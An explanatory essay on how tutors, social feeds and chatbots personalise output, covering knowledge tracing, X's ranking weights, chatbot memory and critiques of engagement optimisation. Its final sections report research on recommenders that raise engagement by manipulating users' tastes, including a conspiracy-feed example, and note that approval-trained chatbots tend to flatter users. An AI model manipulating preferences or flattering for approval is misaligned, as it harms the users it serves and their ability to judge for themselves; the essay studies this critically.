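# Personalised AI systems and the user as co-designer in learning and recommendation

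## What it means to personalise an AI system

Personalisation, or tailoring, means changing what a system shows, says or asks according to who is using it. Search engines, online shops and social media feeds have done this for years. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, pointed out that Facebook may have as many versions of its newsfeed as it has users, and expected chatbots to become personalised in the same way. They also distinguished personalisation from customisation, which fits a system to a field or setting. A hospital customises a chatbot by training it on medical text, and personalises it by making its answers depend on which nurse is using it.

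A nursing student practises drug-dosage calculations in a tutoring program on the bus. She gets two unit conversions wrong, and the program sets her a third. At lunch she opens the social network X, where the first post is an argument about hospital staffing. In the evening she asks a chatbot what to cook, and it suggests a lentil dish because she mentioned in March that she is vegetarian. A classmate using the same three apps would see a different problem, post and recipe.

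Personalisation involves three separate questions: what a system tailors, who decides how it is tailored, and what stays the same for everyone. The two students do different exercises but will sit the same exam, and the safe dose of a drug does not depend on who asks. A shared standard is a rule, fact, curriculum, test or limit that holds for every user.

### What a system can tailor

A system can tailor the selection of material, its order, its style, and the values or facts it expresses. A tutoring system mostly changes the order, while a recommendation feed selects material and then orders it. A chatbot can tailor all four because it writes a new answer each time.

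For language models, Kirk and colleagues use a slightly different division. Preference personalisation adjusts how long, formal and technical an answer is. Value personalisation fits the answer to the user's ideology or moral outlook. Knowledge personalisation means keeping and using information about the user, and it is easy to confuse with tailoring the facts. A chatbot that has stored the student's nut allergy and leaves out the cashews is using a fact about her. If it played down a drug's side effects because her past messages suggested that she would rather not hear about them, it would be changing the facts it gives her. That could do more harm than a badly ordered exercise that wastes ten minutes, because it could leave her with a false belief and no sign that anyone else got a different answer.

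Personalisation is different from a chatbot's personality. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* uses "personality" only for a system's human-like character, such as its tone or backstory. A company can give every user the same cheerful assistant, which has a personality but isn't personalised.

### How a tutor does it

Adaptive tutoring programs typically divide a subject into skills and keep a running estimate of the chance that a student has mastered each one. This is called knowledge tracing. A right answer raises the estimate and a wrong one lowers it. The program then picks a problem on a skill whose estimate is below some threshold, and moves on once the estimate passes it.

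Suppose the threshold is 0.95. The estimate of the student's skill at converting milligrams to micrograms was 0.6 before the bus ride and fell to 0.4 after her two mistakes, so she gets more conversion problems. Her classmate is at 0.96 and moves on to infusion rates. The designers set the same list of skills and the same threshold for both students, so only their route and the time they take differ. Tutors built on chatbots can tailor more. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of one that stores a student's interests and level, tracks her progress on particular concepts and adjusts its explanations to match.

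### How a feed does it

X is the easiest feed to describe exactly, because the company has published its code. X's own overview explains that the feed draws on posts from accounts the viewer follows and on posts from everywhere else. A model called Phoenix then predicts, for each post, how likely this viewer is to take various actions on it. The actions include liking, replying and sharing, and also muting, blocking and reporting. Mintlify's documentation of the code gives the formula that turns these predictions into a ranking:

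score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Actions that signal annoyance have negative weights, so a post that the viewer would probably report sinks.

On 13 August 2026 X added the weights it actually uses, according to Antipov's (2026) report for a Russian security news site, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the release, counts about sixty predictions per post. It lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. A blog is not a strong source, but Antipov's headline gives the same forty-to-one ratio between copying a link and liking. X may well have changed the numbers since.

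The arithmetic can be done by hand. In this example, post A is a photograph of somebody's dog and post B is the argument about hospital staffing. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are the ones from August.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: adds | Post B: probability | Post B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
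| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.04% | −0.094 |
| Score | | | 0.097 | | 0.116 |

The argument ranks higher because the student is more likely to reply to it, even though she is less than half as likely to like it and four times as likely to report it.

JOPR explains that the weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will do something, not a count of what other people have already done. The claim that spread after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore wrong. Reports are also very rare, so they need a large weight to affect the score at all.

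The system then adjusts the summed score in several ways. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, which stops one busy account from filling the screen. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score. In the end, 35 of the few thousand candidate posts reach her.

Only the probabilities are personalised, because they come from the student's own history. The weights and discounts are constants in a configuration file. Someone at X chose how much a reply should count relative to a like, and that choice applies to all users.

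### How a chatbot does it

A language model produces its answer from the text it receives, which engineers call its context. The easiest way to personalise a chatbot is therefore to add information about the user to that text. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) reviews the methods in use, and most of them work this way.

The user can give instructions in a message ("I'm vegetarian, what should I cook?") or write them once in her settings, after which the software adds them to every conversation without showing them.

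The software can also keep a memory by extracting details from the user's chats, saving them outside the model and feeding them back into it later. Sampson and Bogen describe a range of systems, from those that save only what the user tells them to save to those that pick out details unasked.

With retrieved history, the software searches the user's old conversations, files or emails for passages close in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation.

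Finally, a developer can train the model itself on the individual's feedback. Kirk and colleagues mainly envisaged this kind of personalisation, with many branches of one model, each conditioned on a numerical summary of its user. It is still uncommon, and Sampson and Bogen found that developers mostly use such fine-tuning for groups of users or whole fields, though they think training on a single account's history is conceivable.

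A user profile is the stored or inferred information that a system uses to tailor its output. If the profile is written in sentences, the user can in principle read it and delete a line. This is harder when another model has compressed the user's behaviour into a string of numbers, a technique Sampson and Bogen call user modelling. They warn that it can then be difficult even to determine which of the user's characteristics the numbers capture.

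OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory works, compares answers to the same question with and without memory. A user asks what to buy so that the flash on an underwater camera will set its exposure automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it starts from the camera, housing and lights the user owns and recommends one trigger by its product code. OpenAI's showcase examples also include a failure, in which a user home from a trip asks for takeaway food and ChatGPT relies on an outdated memory to suggest places in Singapore that are open at five in the morning.

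### What the main chatbots offer in late 2026

OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, at first as a list of saved notes. Since April 2025, a background process has also compiled memories from past chats without being asked. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, written instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, but the summary is incomplete. The list of sources that may appear under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

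Anthropic's Claude has memory on by default for individual accounts. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a list of topics that the user can open, edit or delete one at a time. Memory excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and it excludes immigration status and criminal history even if the user asks to include them. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations.

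Google's Gemini has been able to draw on a subscriber's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search since January 2026, first in the United States. Google's *Release Notes* state that this connection is off until the user turns it on. Since March, users have also been able to import memories from a rival chatbot. Google did not add a page for viewing and editing what Gemini has stored until November. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, noted that Google officially limits this page to adult subscribers in the United States, but found it working on a free account abroad.

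Meta AI stores details from chats and, according to Meta's help page, shares them across the user's linked accounts. The company's newer agent, Muse, acts on such details without waiting for a question. In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

### Who does the adapting

An adaptive system changes itself by inferring what the user needs or likes, whereas the user deliberately changes an adaptable system through settings, rules or written instructions. Sampson and Bogen make nearly the same distinction between platform-initiated and user-initiated personalisation. Most products combine the two. ChatGPT's memory is adaptive and its custom instructions are adaptable. Claude builds its memory by inference, but a user who opens the list and rewrites an entry is treating it as an adaptable system.

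The two kinds tend to rely on different evidence. Revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests she wants, and stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. Feeds rely mainly on revealed preference in the form of engagement, which is measured use such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. Revealed and stated preferences can differ. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* examined an earlier formula, from when X was still Twitter, and noted with approval that there was no sign it predicted how long a user would pause over a post. People stare at trashy material they would never choose to share, so a feed that rewards staring will supply more of it. In X's weights of August 2026, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score. Feeds can also use stated preferences, through buttons such as "not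 interested", and the Institute approved of the high weight Twitter's formula gave these.

The tutor does not fit this scheme well. It is adaptive, but it infers what the student cannot yet do rather than what she wants, and she may not want to do a third unit conversion.

Users can be involved to three degrees. At the first, they only leave behavioural traces. The student who pauses over the staffing argument has supplied data, perhaps without knowing it, and someone else has decided how to use the data. At the second, she changes her own copy of the system, but nobody else's, by writing instructions, correcting a memory, or using the topic controls that Instagram and Facebook now have. At the third, she helps design the system everyone uses, for instance by having a say in which skills a tutor covers or what a chatbot should treat as a good answer. Co-design, in the sense of taking part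 in decisions about how a system works, begins at the second degree and is complete only at the third.

A few people already influence the shared version of a chatbot, though they hardly design it. Companies train their models on ratings from paid workers, who compare answers following company guidelines on what counts as good. Kirk and colleagues found that these groups typically had fewer than a hundred workers. In one project, five contractors produced half of the data, and in another, about twenty workers produced 80% of it. Kirk and colleagues call the outcome implicit personalisation, because the model is fitted to the raters rather than to the people who will use it.

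## The case for systems that learn what each person needs

A chatbot fitted to a small group of paid raters will mostly suit people who think like them. Researchers who build adaptive systems would rather fit a system to each user by inferring her needs from her behaviour. They have argued for this in teaching for decades, and the case is more fully developed there than for feeds or chatbots.

### One pace for thirty students

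A teacher with thirty students has to choose one pace. Hamsa Bastani, who studies AI tutors at the University of Pennsylvania, told Knowledge at Wharton in 2026 that this means aiming at roughly the 33rd percentile of the class. The strongest students then learn little, and the teacher often still can't reach the weakest.

Mastery learning, which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom advocated from 1968, holds all students to the same standard but lets them take different amounts of time to reach it. Students take a short test at the end of each unit, and those who score below a set mark get corrections and another test before they go on. The method assumes that aptitude mostly determines how long a student takes to learn something, rather than whether she can learn it at all. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development helps to decide what she should work on next.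 It covers tasks she can't yet do alone but can do with help. Easier tasks would waste her time, and she wouldn't yet know enough to learn from harder ones.

In a 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem", Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations (SD), enough to lift an average student to the 98th percentile. Researchers usually express such gains as an effect size in SD, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. Bloom inferred that most students could learn far more than they do, and that schools needed a cheaper way to help them than giving each one a private tutor.

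Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* traces the two-SD figure to two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children to ordinary lessons, to mastery learning in a class, or to mastery learning with a tutor. After three weeks, the tutored children were two SD ahead of the ordinary classes. But they had also taken extra quizzes and received corrections whenever they scored below 80 or 90%. The mastery classes, which had the quizzes and corrections but no tutors, were more than one SD ahead. In *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Kulik and Fletcher (2016) attribute 1.2 SD of the total to mastery learning and 0.8 SD to the tutors, and point out that neither experiment tested tutoring by itself.

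The tests also inflated the result because they covered only what the children had just studied, probability or map-making, and both topics were new to them. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies, which Education Next cites, found an average effect of 0.84 SD on tests the researchers had written and 0.27 SD on standardised ones. A 2020 review of 96 randomised studies found an average effect of 0.37 SD, and none of the 96 reached 2 SD. Kulik and Fletcher compare five earlier reviews of tutoring, which have a median effect of 0.40 SD.

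Two SD is therefore a poor guide to what a tutor adds, but the breakdown still supports the case for adaptive software. More than half of the gain came from testing students, correcting them and testing them again until they passed, and a computer can do that for a whole class at once.

### Tracing what a student knows

Adaptive tutors usually estimate a student's mastery with a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes an early version, part of a program that taught university students to write short pieces of Lisp code.

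The method treats every skill as either learned or not learned, and needs four numbers for each. Suppose that the nursing student has just started on infusion rates, and that the numbers are these:

- **Current estimate (p):** the chance that she has already mastered the skill, 0.30.
- **Guess (g):** the chance that she answers correctly without having mastered it, 0.20.
- **Slip (s):** the chance that she answers wrongly although she has mastered it, 0.10.
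- **Learning rate (t):** the chance that she masters it by working through one problem, if she had not done so before, 0.15.

After each answer, the program uses Bayes' rule to find the chance that the student has mastered the skill, given her answer. It then adds the chance that she has just learned it from this problem.

After a correct answer: m = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

After a wrong answer: m = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

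In both cases: next estimate = m + (1 − m)t

| Step | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has mastered it and answers this way | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| Has not mastered it and answers this way | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |
| Chance of mastery, given the answer (m) | 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66 | 0.03 / 0.59 = 0.05 |
| Next estimate | 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.15 = 0.71 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.19 |

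One correct answer more than doubles the estimate. Two more raise it to 0.93 and then 0.99, past the usual threshold of 0.95. If she gets the first problem wrong, the estimate is 0.19, and three correct answers then raise it to 0.59, 0.89 and 0.98. An early mistake therefore means she needs only one extra problem to pass the threshold.

These numbers are invented but plausible. Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, fitted the model to records from ASSISTments, a maths program. They got a starting estimate of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26 for factorising polynomials.

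The 25 students who used Corbett and Anderson's tutor all did the same 40 exercises, then extra ones until every estimate of their mastery reached 0.95. One student needed a single extra exercise and another needed 49, a range that a fixed worksheet can't accommodate. The model's predictions of how often students would get each step right correlated well with their actual results (0.71, where 1 is perfect). But the students who needed the most practice still tended to do worse on the quiz afterwards. If everyone had truly reached the same level of mastery, that pattern should have mostly disappeared.

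Corbett and Anderson suspected that using the same four numbers for every student was part of the trouble. Someone who learns faster than the model assumes will get practice she doesn't need, while a slower classmate will move on too early.

### What a right answer leaves out

Later researchers have loosened many of the model's assumptions. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) notes that the standard version assumes that students never forget and that skills are unrelated. Badrinath and colleagues list variants that give harder problems their own guess and slip rates, let learning rates differ between students, or allow for forgetting. They also mention a finding that adding a forgetting rate let the old model match a neural network on several datasets.

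The input is still one right-or-wrong mark per problem, and that mark can hide differences between students. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of course notes, explains that only the first attempt at a problem counts and that asking for help usually counts as a wrong answer. A student who misplaces a decimal point, one who asks for a hint to check her method and one who has no idea where to begin would all get the same mark.

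A correct answer can also give a false picture of what a student understands. Corbett and Anderson noticed that students could pass exercises on simple Lisp lists by relying on their everyday idea of a list, without grasping how lists nest inside one another. This gap may have caused them difficulty several sections later.

Some evidence suggests that finer signals help. In *Quality Symposium* (VanLehn, 2012), a set of slides summarising many comparisons, tutors that respond only to the final answer beat no tutoring by 0.31 SD, and those that respond to each step beat it by 0.76 SD. Tutors that respond to even smaller units beat it by only 0.40 SD, so finer isn't always better. A tutor that follows each step can also give more feedback, so the gain may come as much from the extra feedback as from a better estimate of what the student knows.

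### Reading code and conversations

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a platform for a Python course in Taipei high schools, described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Right-or-wrong marks were close to useless on this platform. Students could resubmit a program as often as they liked, but couldn't move on until it worked. Hardly anyone succeeded the first time, often because of a trivial syntax error, and everyone who moved on had eventually succeeded. Bayesian knowledge tracing based on first attempts would never have shown that any student had mastered anything. With the numbers in the example above, the estimate gets stuck at about 0.17 if the wrong answers continue, however much the student is learning.

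The researchers therefore measured effort by counting how many serious attempts a student needed. A language model compared each version of the student's code with the previous one and counted it as an attempt only if the logic, approach or function had changed. For example, adding a check that an internet address has four parts counted, but adding spaces around an equals sign did not. This filtered count explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions. The filtering clearly helped, although neither share is large.

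In place of a single chance of mastery, the program estimates a knowledge state with three parts: how much effort a problem costs the student at the start, how little it will cost her in the long run, and how fast she gets from one to the other. Chung and colleagues connect them with an equation:

next effort = long-run effort + (current effort − long-run effort) × e^(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

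Difficulty is rated 0 (easy), 1 (medium), 2 (hard) or 3 (very hard). Suppose a student needs six attempts now, will eventually need two, and has a speed of 0.2. Her expected effort falls to 5.1 attempts after one easy problem, or to 3.7 after one very hard one. The researchers wrote the equation by hand to match patterns in a pilot study, and it assumes that harder problems teach more.

The program can't observe the three parts directly, so it uses a particle filter. It keeps a list of possible knowledge states, taken from earlier students, and gives each one a weight. After every problem it raises the weight of the states that predicted the student's effort well and lowers the others. Suppose there are only two states, equally likely, with one predicting about four attempts at the next problem and the other about two, and the student needs one. The researchers used the Poisson distribution,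 the standard formula for counts, which gives one attempt a probability of 7% under the first state and 27% under the second. The weight on the second state therefore rises from 50% to 79%.

The starting weights also differ between students. A separate model predicts whether a student will be a fast or slow learner in the coming module, using data such as how long they took on earlier problems and how they talk to the course's chatbot. A language model scores those conversations from 1 to 10, giving high marks for asking how something works and low marks for demanding the answer. The prediction model correctly ranks a random pair of one fast and one slow learner 72% of the time, compared with 64% without the signals from chats and code.

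Finally, the program chooses the difficulty of the next problem. For each of the four levels, it simulates fifty possible futures, each ten problems long, and picks the level with the best average score. It plans again after every problem. A simulated problem earns full marks if its difficulty matches the student's current skill, and loses a quarter of a mark for each level it is off, which turns the zone of proximal development into a formula. The student with a speed of 0.2 would get three easy problems before her first medium one if the program knew her numbers exactly, but only one if her speed were 0.5.

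In simulations, the full method scored 0.942 out of 1, Bayesian knowledge tracing 0.673 and a fixed sequence 0.578. But the simulated students followed the researchers' own equations, which favoured their method. The simulations are more useful for comparing the method's parts. A version that looked only one problem ahead scored 0.931, and one that left the chat and code signals out of the starting prediction scored 0.935, so the more elaborate parts added little. In the real course, the adaptive sequence raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a fixed one.

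### Learners do not know what they do not know

Students need such a system because they often can't choose their own practice well. Angel Chung, the study's first author, told Knowledge at Wharton that people think of AI as already personalised because it responds to whatever they ask, whereas in education "you often don't know what question to ask". To pick the right exercise, a student has to know what she is missing, and a beginner usually can't tell.

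In one conversation from the Taipei course, a student had to write code to determine whether a number is odd. The student asked the chatbot how to solve it, then for a hint, then whether "if" might be involved, and finally for the answer. The chatbot had mentioned the remainder after division, which is the key to the problem, but the student never asked about it. Corbett and Anderson had seen much the same problem decades earlier. Their students could request help at every step, but some still floundered, so the tutor began to choose extra exercises for them.

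This is a good argument against leaving novices to choose unaided. It is weaker against letting a student choose after seeing the program's estimate, and it becomes weaker still as she gains expertise. It also assumes that the goal is already set. The syllabus determines what a nursing student needs to know about infusion rates, but if she would rather specialise in something else, no record of her attempts will show that.

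### Less searching, and a better fit for unusual users

For feeds, the case for inference begins with volume, since nobody could sort through thousands of candidate posts by hand several times a day.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to chatbots in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. Personalised ranking has helped people find things in fewer searches, and Kirk and colleagues expect a personalised chatbot to need fewer prompts, similarly. A personalised model can use information about its user to fill in some of what a prompt leaves unsaid.

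Kirk and colleagues compare an ordinary chatbot to an off-the-shelf suit, which may fit someone of average build well. People whom the default fits badly have the most to gain from a personalised system. They mention speakers of dialects, people writing in a second language and people with disabilities. They also cite an early system that put Western customs first when asked what a wedding looks like. A couple planning a wedding in Jaipur would have to correct it, and would probably have to repeat the correction the next day.

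Inferring what each person needs is attractive because it can be fairer as well as more convenient. If users have to adjust a system themselves, most of the work falls on those furthest from the average. Inference spares them that work, but Kirk and colleagues warn that it also brings more profiling and a greater threat to privacy. For example, a system may guess someone's background from her spelling without her consent, and the guess may be wrong.

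The parallel with teaching is also limited. When a tutor estimates that a student has mastered infusion rates, the student's exam result tests that estimate, but no exam checks a feed's estimates of its users. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that a personalised chatbot will give people what they would endorse on reflection, particularly when it learns from implicit signals.

### Does predicting from the past narrow the learner?

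In *Beyond personalization*, Verghis, Jose and colleagues (2025) argue that adaptive systems judge learners by what they have already done, not by what they could do. They say this leads to "self-looping" personalisation, in which students keep getting what is familiar and what they are already good at, and can seldom see or challenge the system's choices. The article is an opinion piece with no data of its own, but the worry is reasonable.

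That description is partly wrong for a mastery tutor, which uses a student's past work to find out what she can't do yet and moves her on once she can. The Taipei program also either kept students at the same level or moved them to a harder one, Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton. Everyone had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module, so a low estimate of a student's ability could not keep her on easy problems permanently.

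Chung and colleagues did not treat a slow start as a sign of low ability. In the pilot, students who finished with good results had progressed at very different speeds, so the researchers estimated speed separately for each student in each module. A student who was slow with loops could still count as fast with functions.

The complaint about control is harder to answer. The Taipei program chose the difficulty of every problem, and if its estimate of a student was wrong, she could correct it only by solving the problems it gave her. Verghis and colleagues want learners to be able to see why a system recommends something and to override it, and they point out that the course platforms edX and FutureLearn already allow some of this. Allowing overrides would require little change to the inference view. The program could treat a student's request for a harder problem as further evidence, and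 her next few attempts would show whether she was right.

The objection is stronger for feeds and chatbots. Kirk and colleagues themselves list narrower information diets and increasingly uniform tastes among the risks of personalisation. X uses predictions based on a viewer's own history to rank posts, even those from accounts she doesn't follow. Its ranking has no equivalent to the two very hard problems that every student in Taipei had to solve.

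## The case against optimising for engagement

Someone who replies to an argument on X is likely to reply to the next one, whether or not she is glad she read it. Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement use her replies as a sign that she values reading such posts. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this can go wrong even if the company cares only about its users' happiness.

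Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill it, but the guest may be hoping that somebody takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more. Advertising revenue gives companies another reason to keep people scrolling, but Kleinberg and colleagues leave it out of their model. A free browser plug-in that re-ranked a user's feed for her own good would make the same mistakes if it could learn only from her behaviour.

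### One user, two selves

The model divides the user into a reflective self, which weighs costs and benefits, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. It counts the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. She goes through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

- **Value (v):** what an item is worth to her reflective self while she is still interested.
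- **Alternative (W):** what she would get from spending the same time on something else.
- **Span (q):** the chance, after each item, that her reflective self still wants more.
- **Moreishness (p):** the chance that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she carries on without deciding to.

At first she wants to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W because she gets nothing from it. Adding the two parts gives:

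items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Her reflective self anticipates all this when deciding whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the net benefit would be negative. The company can count the items she sees but can't observe her net benefit.

Suppose a user's best alternative is worth 4 in the time it takes to view one item. Feed A has items worth 5 each, and she wants two of them on average. Feed B has items worth 4.1 each, and she wants ten.

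| Feed | Value | Span | Moreishness | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| A, slightly moreish | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| A, more moreish | 5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0 |
| A, very moreish | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The user opens feeds A and B willingly, and both leave her better off. Engagement is five times higher on B, but the benefit is half as large. A company that compared the two in an experiment and selected for engagement would keep B.

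The impulsive self never acts in that comparison, so it doesn't depend on addiction or weak will. Feed B may just take longer to give her what she came for. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A nursing student who needed ten videos to learn how to set an infusion pump would appear very satisfied in the engagement data.

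The last three rows add the impulsive self. As the company makes feed A more moreish, engagement rises slightly and the benefit falls. At a moreishness of one third, she sees the most items and gains nothing. Slightly beyond that, she quits. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the session lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users.

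Engagement is sometimes a reasonable guide. More moreish items may also be more valuable, so engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. If no item is very moreish and all are worth about the same, the user loses little by being shown the most engaging feed. Kleinberg and colleagues give an upper limit on this loss. For feeds A and B, the limit is about 1.8 and the actual loss is 1.

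All of this shows what could happen, but the four numbers have not been measured on a real platform. One might also object to treating the reflective self as the real user, since a person can be content with an aimless evening. The comparison of A and B still holds if we accept that objection, so it is a stronger argument than the potato chip example.

### Temptation, and what the user would otherwise be doing

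Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask which item a person picks rather than how long she stays. They give each item two properties. Enrichment is what she really wants to get out of it, and temptation is its immediate pull. She picks whatever has the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for people who give in to temptation more easily. For most users in the simulations, it is close to 0.25. The user can also do something off the platform, and this outside option has its own enrichment and temptation. The numbers below are invented.

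| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score (λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising for an exam | 8 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Serious documentary | 5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Popular-science show | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Online gambling | −3 | 5 | 3.00 |

Suppose the student will revise if the platform recommends nothing. If it recommends the documentary, she watches that instead, and if it adds cat videos, she watches those. An extra suggestion can therefore do her almost any amount of harm, whereas in standard theory it can't hurt, because the user is free to ignore it. The platform would serve her best by recommending nothing, or something dull enough that she chooses to revise.

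Now suppose she would otherwise gamble. The documentary isn't tempting enough to stop her, but the popular-science show is, and even the cat videos do some good. A platform that recommended only the most worthwhile items would therefore fail her too. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, sent it back unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight.

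Anwar and colleagues' method recommends the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, including enrichment from whatever the user does if she turns the item down. It beat ranking by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone and by temptation alone. But the simulated users followed the same choice rule that the method assumes, and a further test on real film ratings used synthetic clicks. Anwar and colleagues say the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it.

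A user might try to train the system by turning down what she will regret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines when this is worthwhile. Suppose a tempting item holds her for ten minutes and a useful one for four. If she opens the tempting kind more than 40% of the time, it still brings the platform more minutes on average, so she has to open it less often than that. She gives up some enjoyment with each refusal and gets better recommendations only later, so only users who look far enough ahead gain from the effort. Shirali finds that an extra click to signal disinterest, even one that is a small nuisance, greatly reduces the foresight a user needs.

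### When a system gains by changing the user

The argument so far has assumed that the user's tastes are fixed. A system that plans ahead can also raise engagement by changing those tastes to make the user easier to engage. A short-sighted recommender picks whatever is likely to get the best reaction now. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise total engagement over the long run, can accept a worse reaction today for better ones next month.

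In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender and users whose tastes changed over time. They represented tastes and items as directions, and users valued an item more when its direction was closer to that of their taste. Tastes drifted towards what users expected to see. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

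The researchers scored each recommender by engagement, then scored the same choices twice more, once by the tastes users started with and once by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by starting tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
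| Planning ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting users towards a single region of taste. By users' original standards, what they ended up consuming had slightly negative value. A company that tracked only engagement would have called this a success. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but much less.

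For the third recommender, Carroll and colleagues changed the goal so that an item also had to suit the other two sets of tastes. Engagement fell a little below the short-sighted system's, and the other scores rose sharply. The method still worked when the recommender trained on a model of users built only from their past choices, which is all a real company would have.

This experiment shows that the incentive can exist but doesn't measure how strong it is on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues built a setting that rewarded the recommender for shifting users' tastes, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful shifting happens in practice. X's published formula predicts immediate reactions to each post, so it is closer to the short-sighted kind of recommender. Other companies, including YouTube and Meta, have worked on training recommenders for the longer term.

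### Which version of the user counts?

The obvious remedy, telling the system to satisfy the user's preferences without changing them, is ambiguous, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Whatever the assistant does, it will go against one of her wishes.

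The ambiguity is worse when the system can influence which wish she ends up with. In another of their examples, Bob would hate a feed full of conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later showing at +100. The second showing cancels the first, and the third brings the total above what the system would have scored by leaving him alone. If the system adds up his satisfaction at each moment, converting him is the best policy over any period longer than two steps.

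Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out sceptical. If he already believed the theories when the company recorded his preferences, the system would keep him believing them, even if he began to doubt. Following initial preferences can also make someone miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that optimised for his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

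Letting the final version of the person judge is riskier still, because the system can do anything the person will approve of afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots trained on people's approval flatter them. The system could instead use the preferences the person would have developed without it, but then it could not help the person improve on them. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. Bob's two versions agree on so little that this rule would never let the system act.

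Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind. Each either allows influence the person might object to or is too cautious to be much use. Making the system optimise only for immediate results doesn't solve the problem either, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later. YouTube experimented with planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

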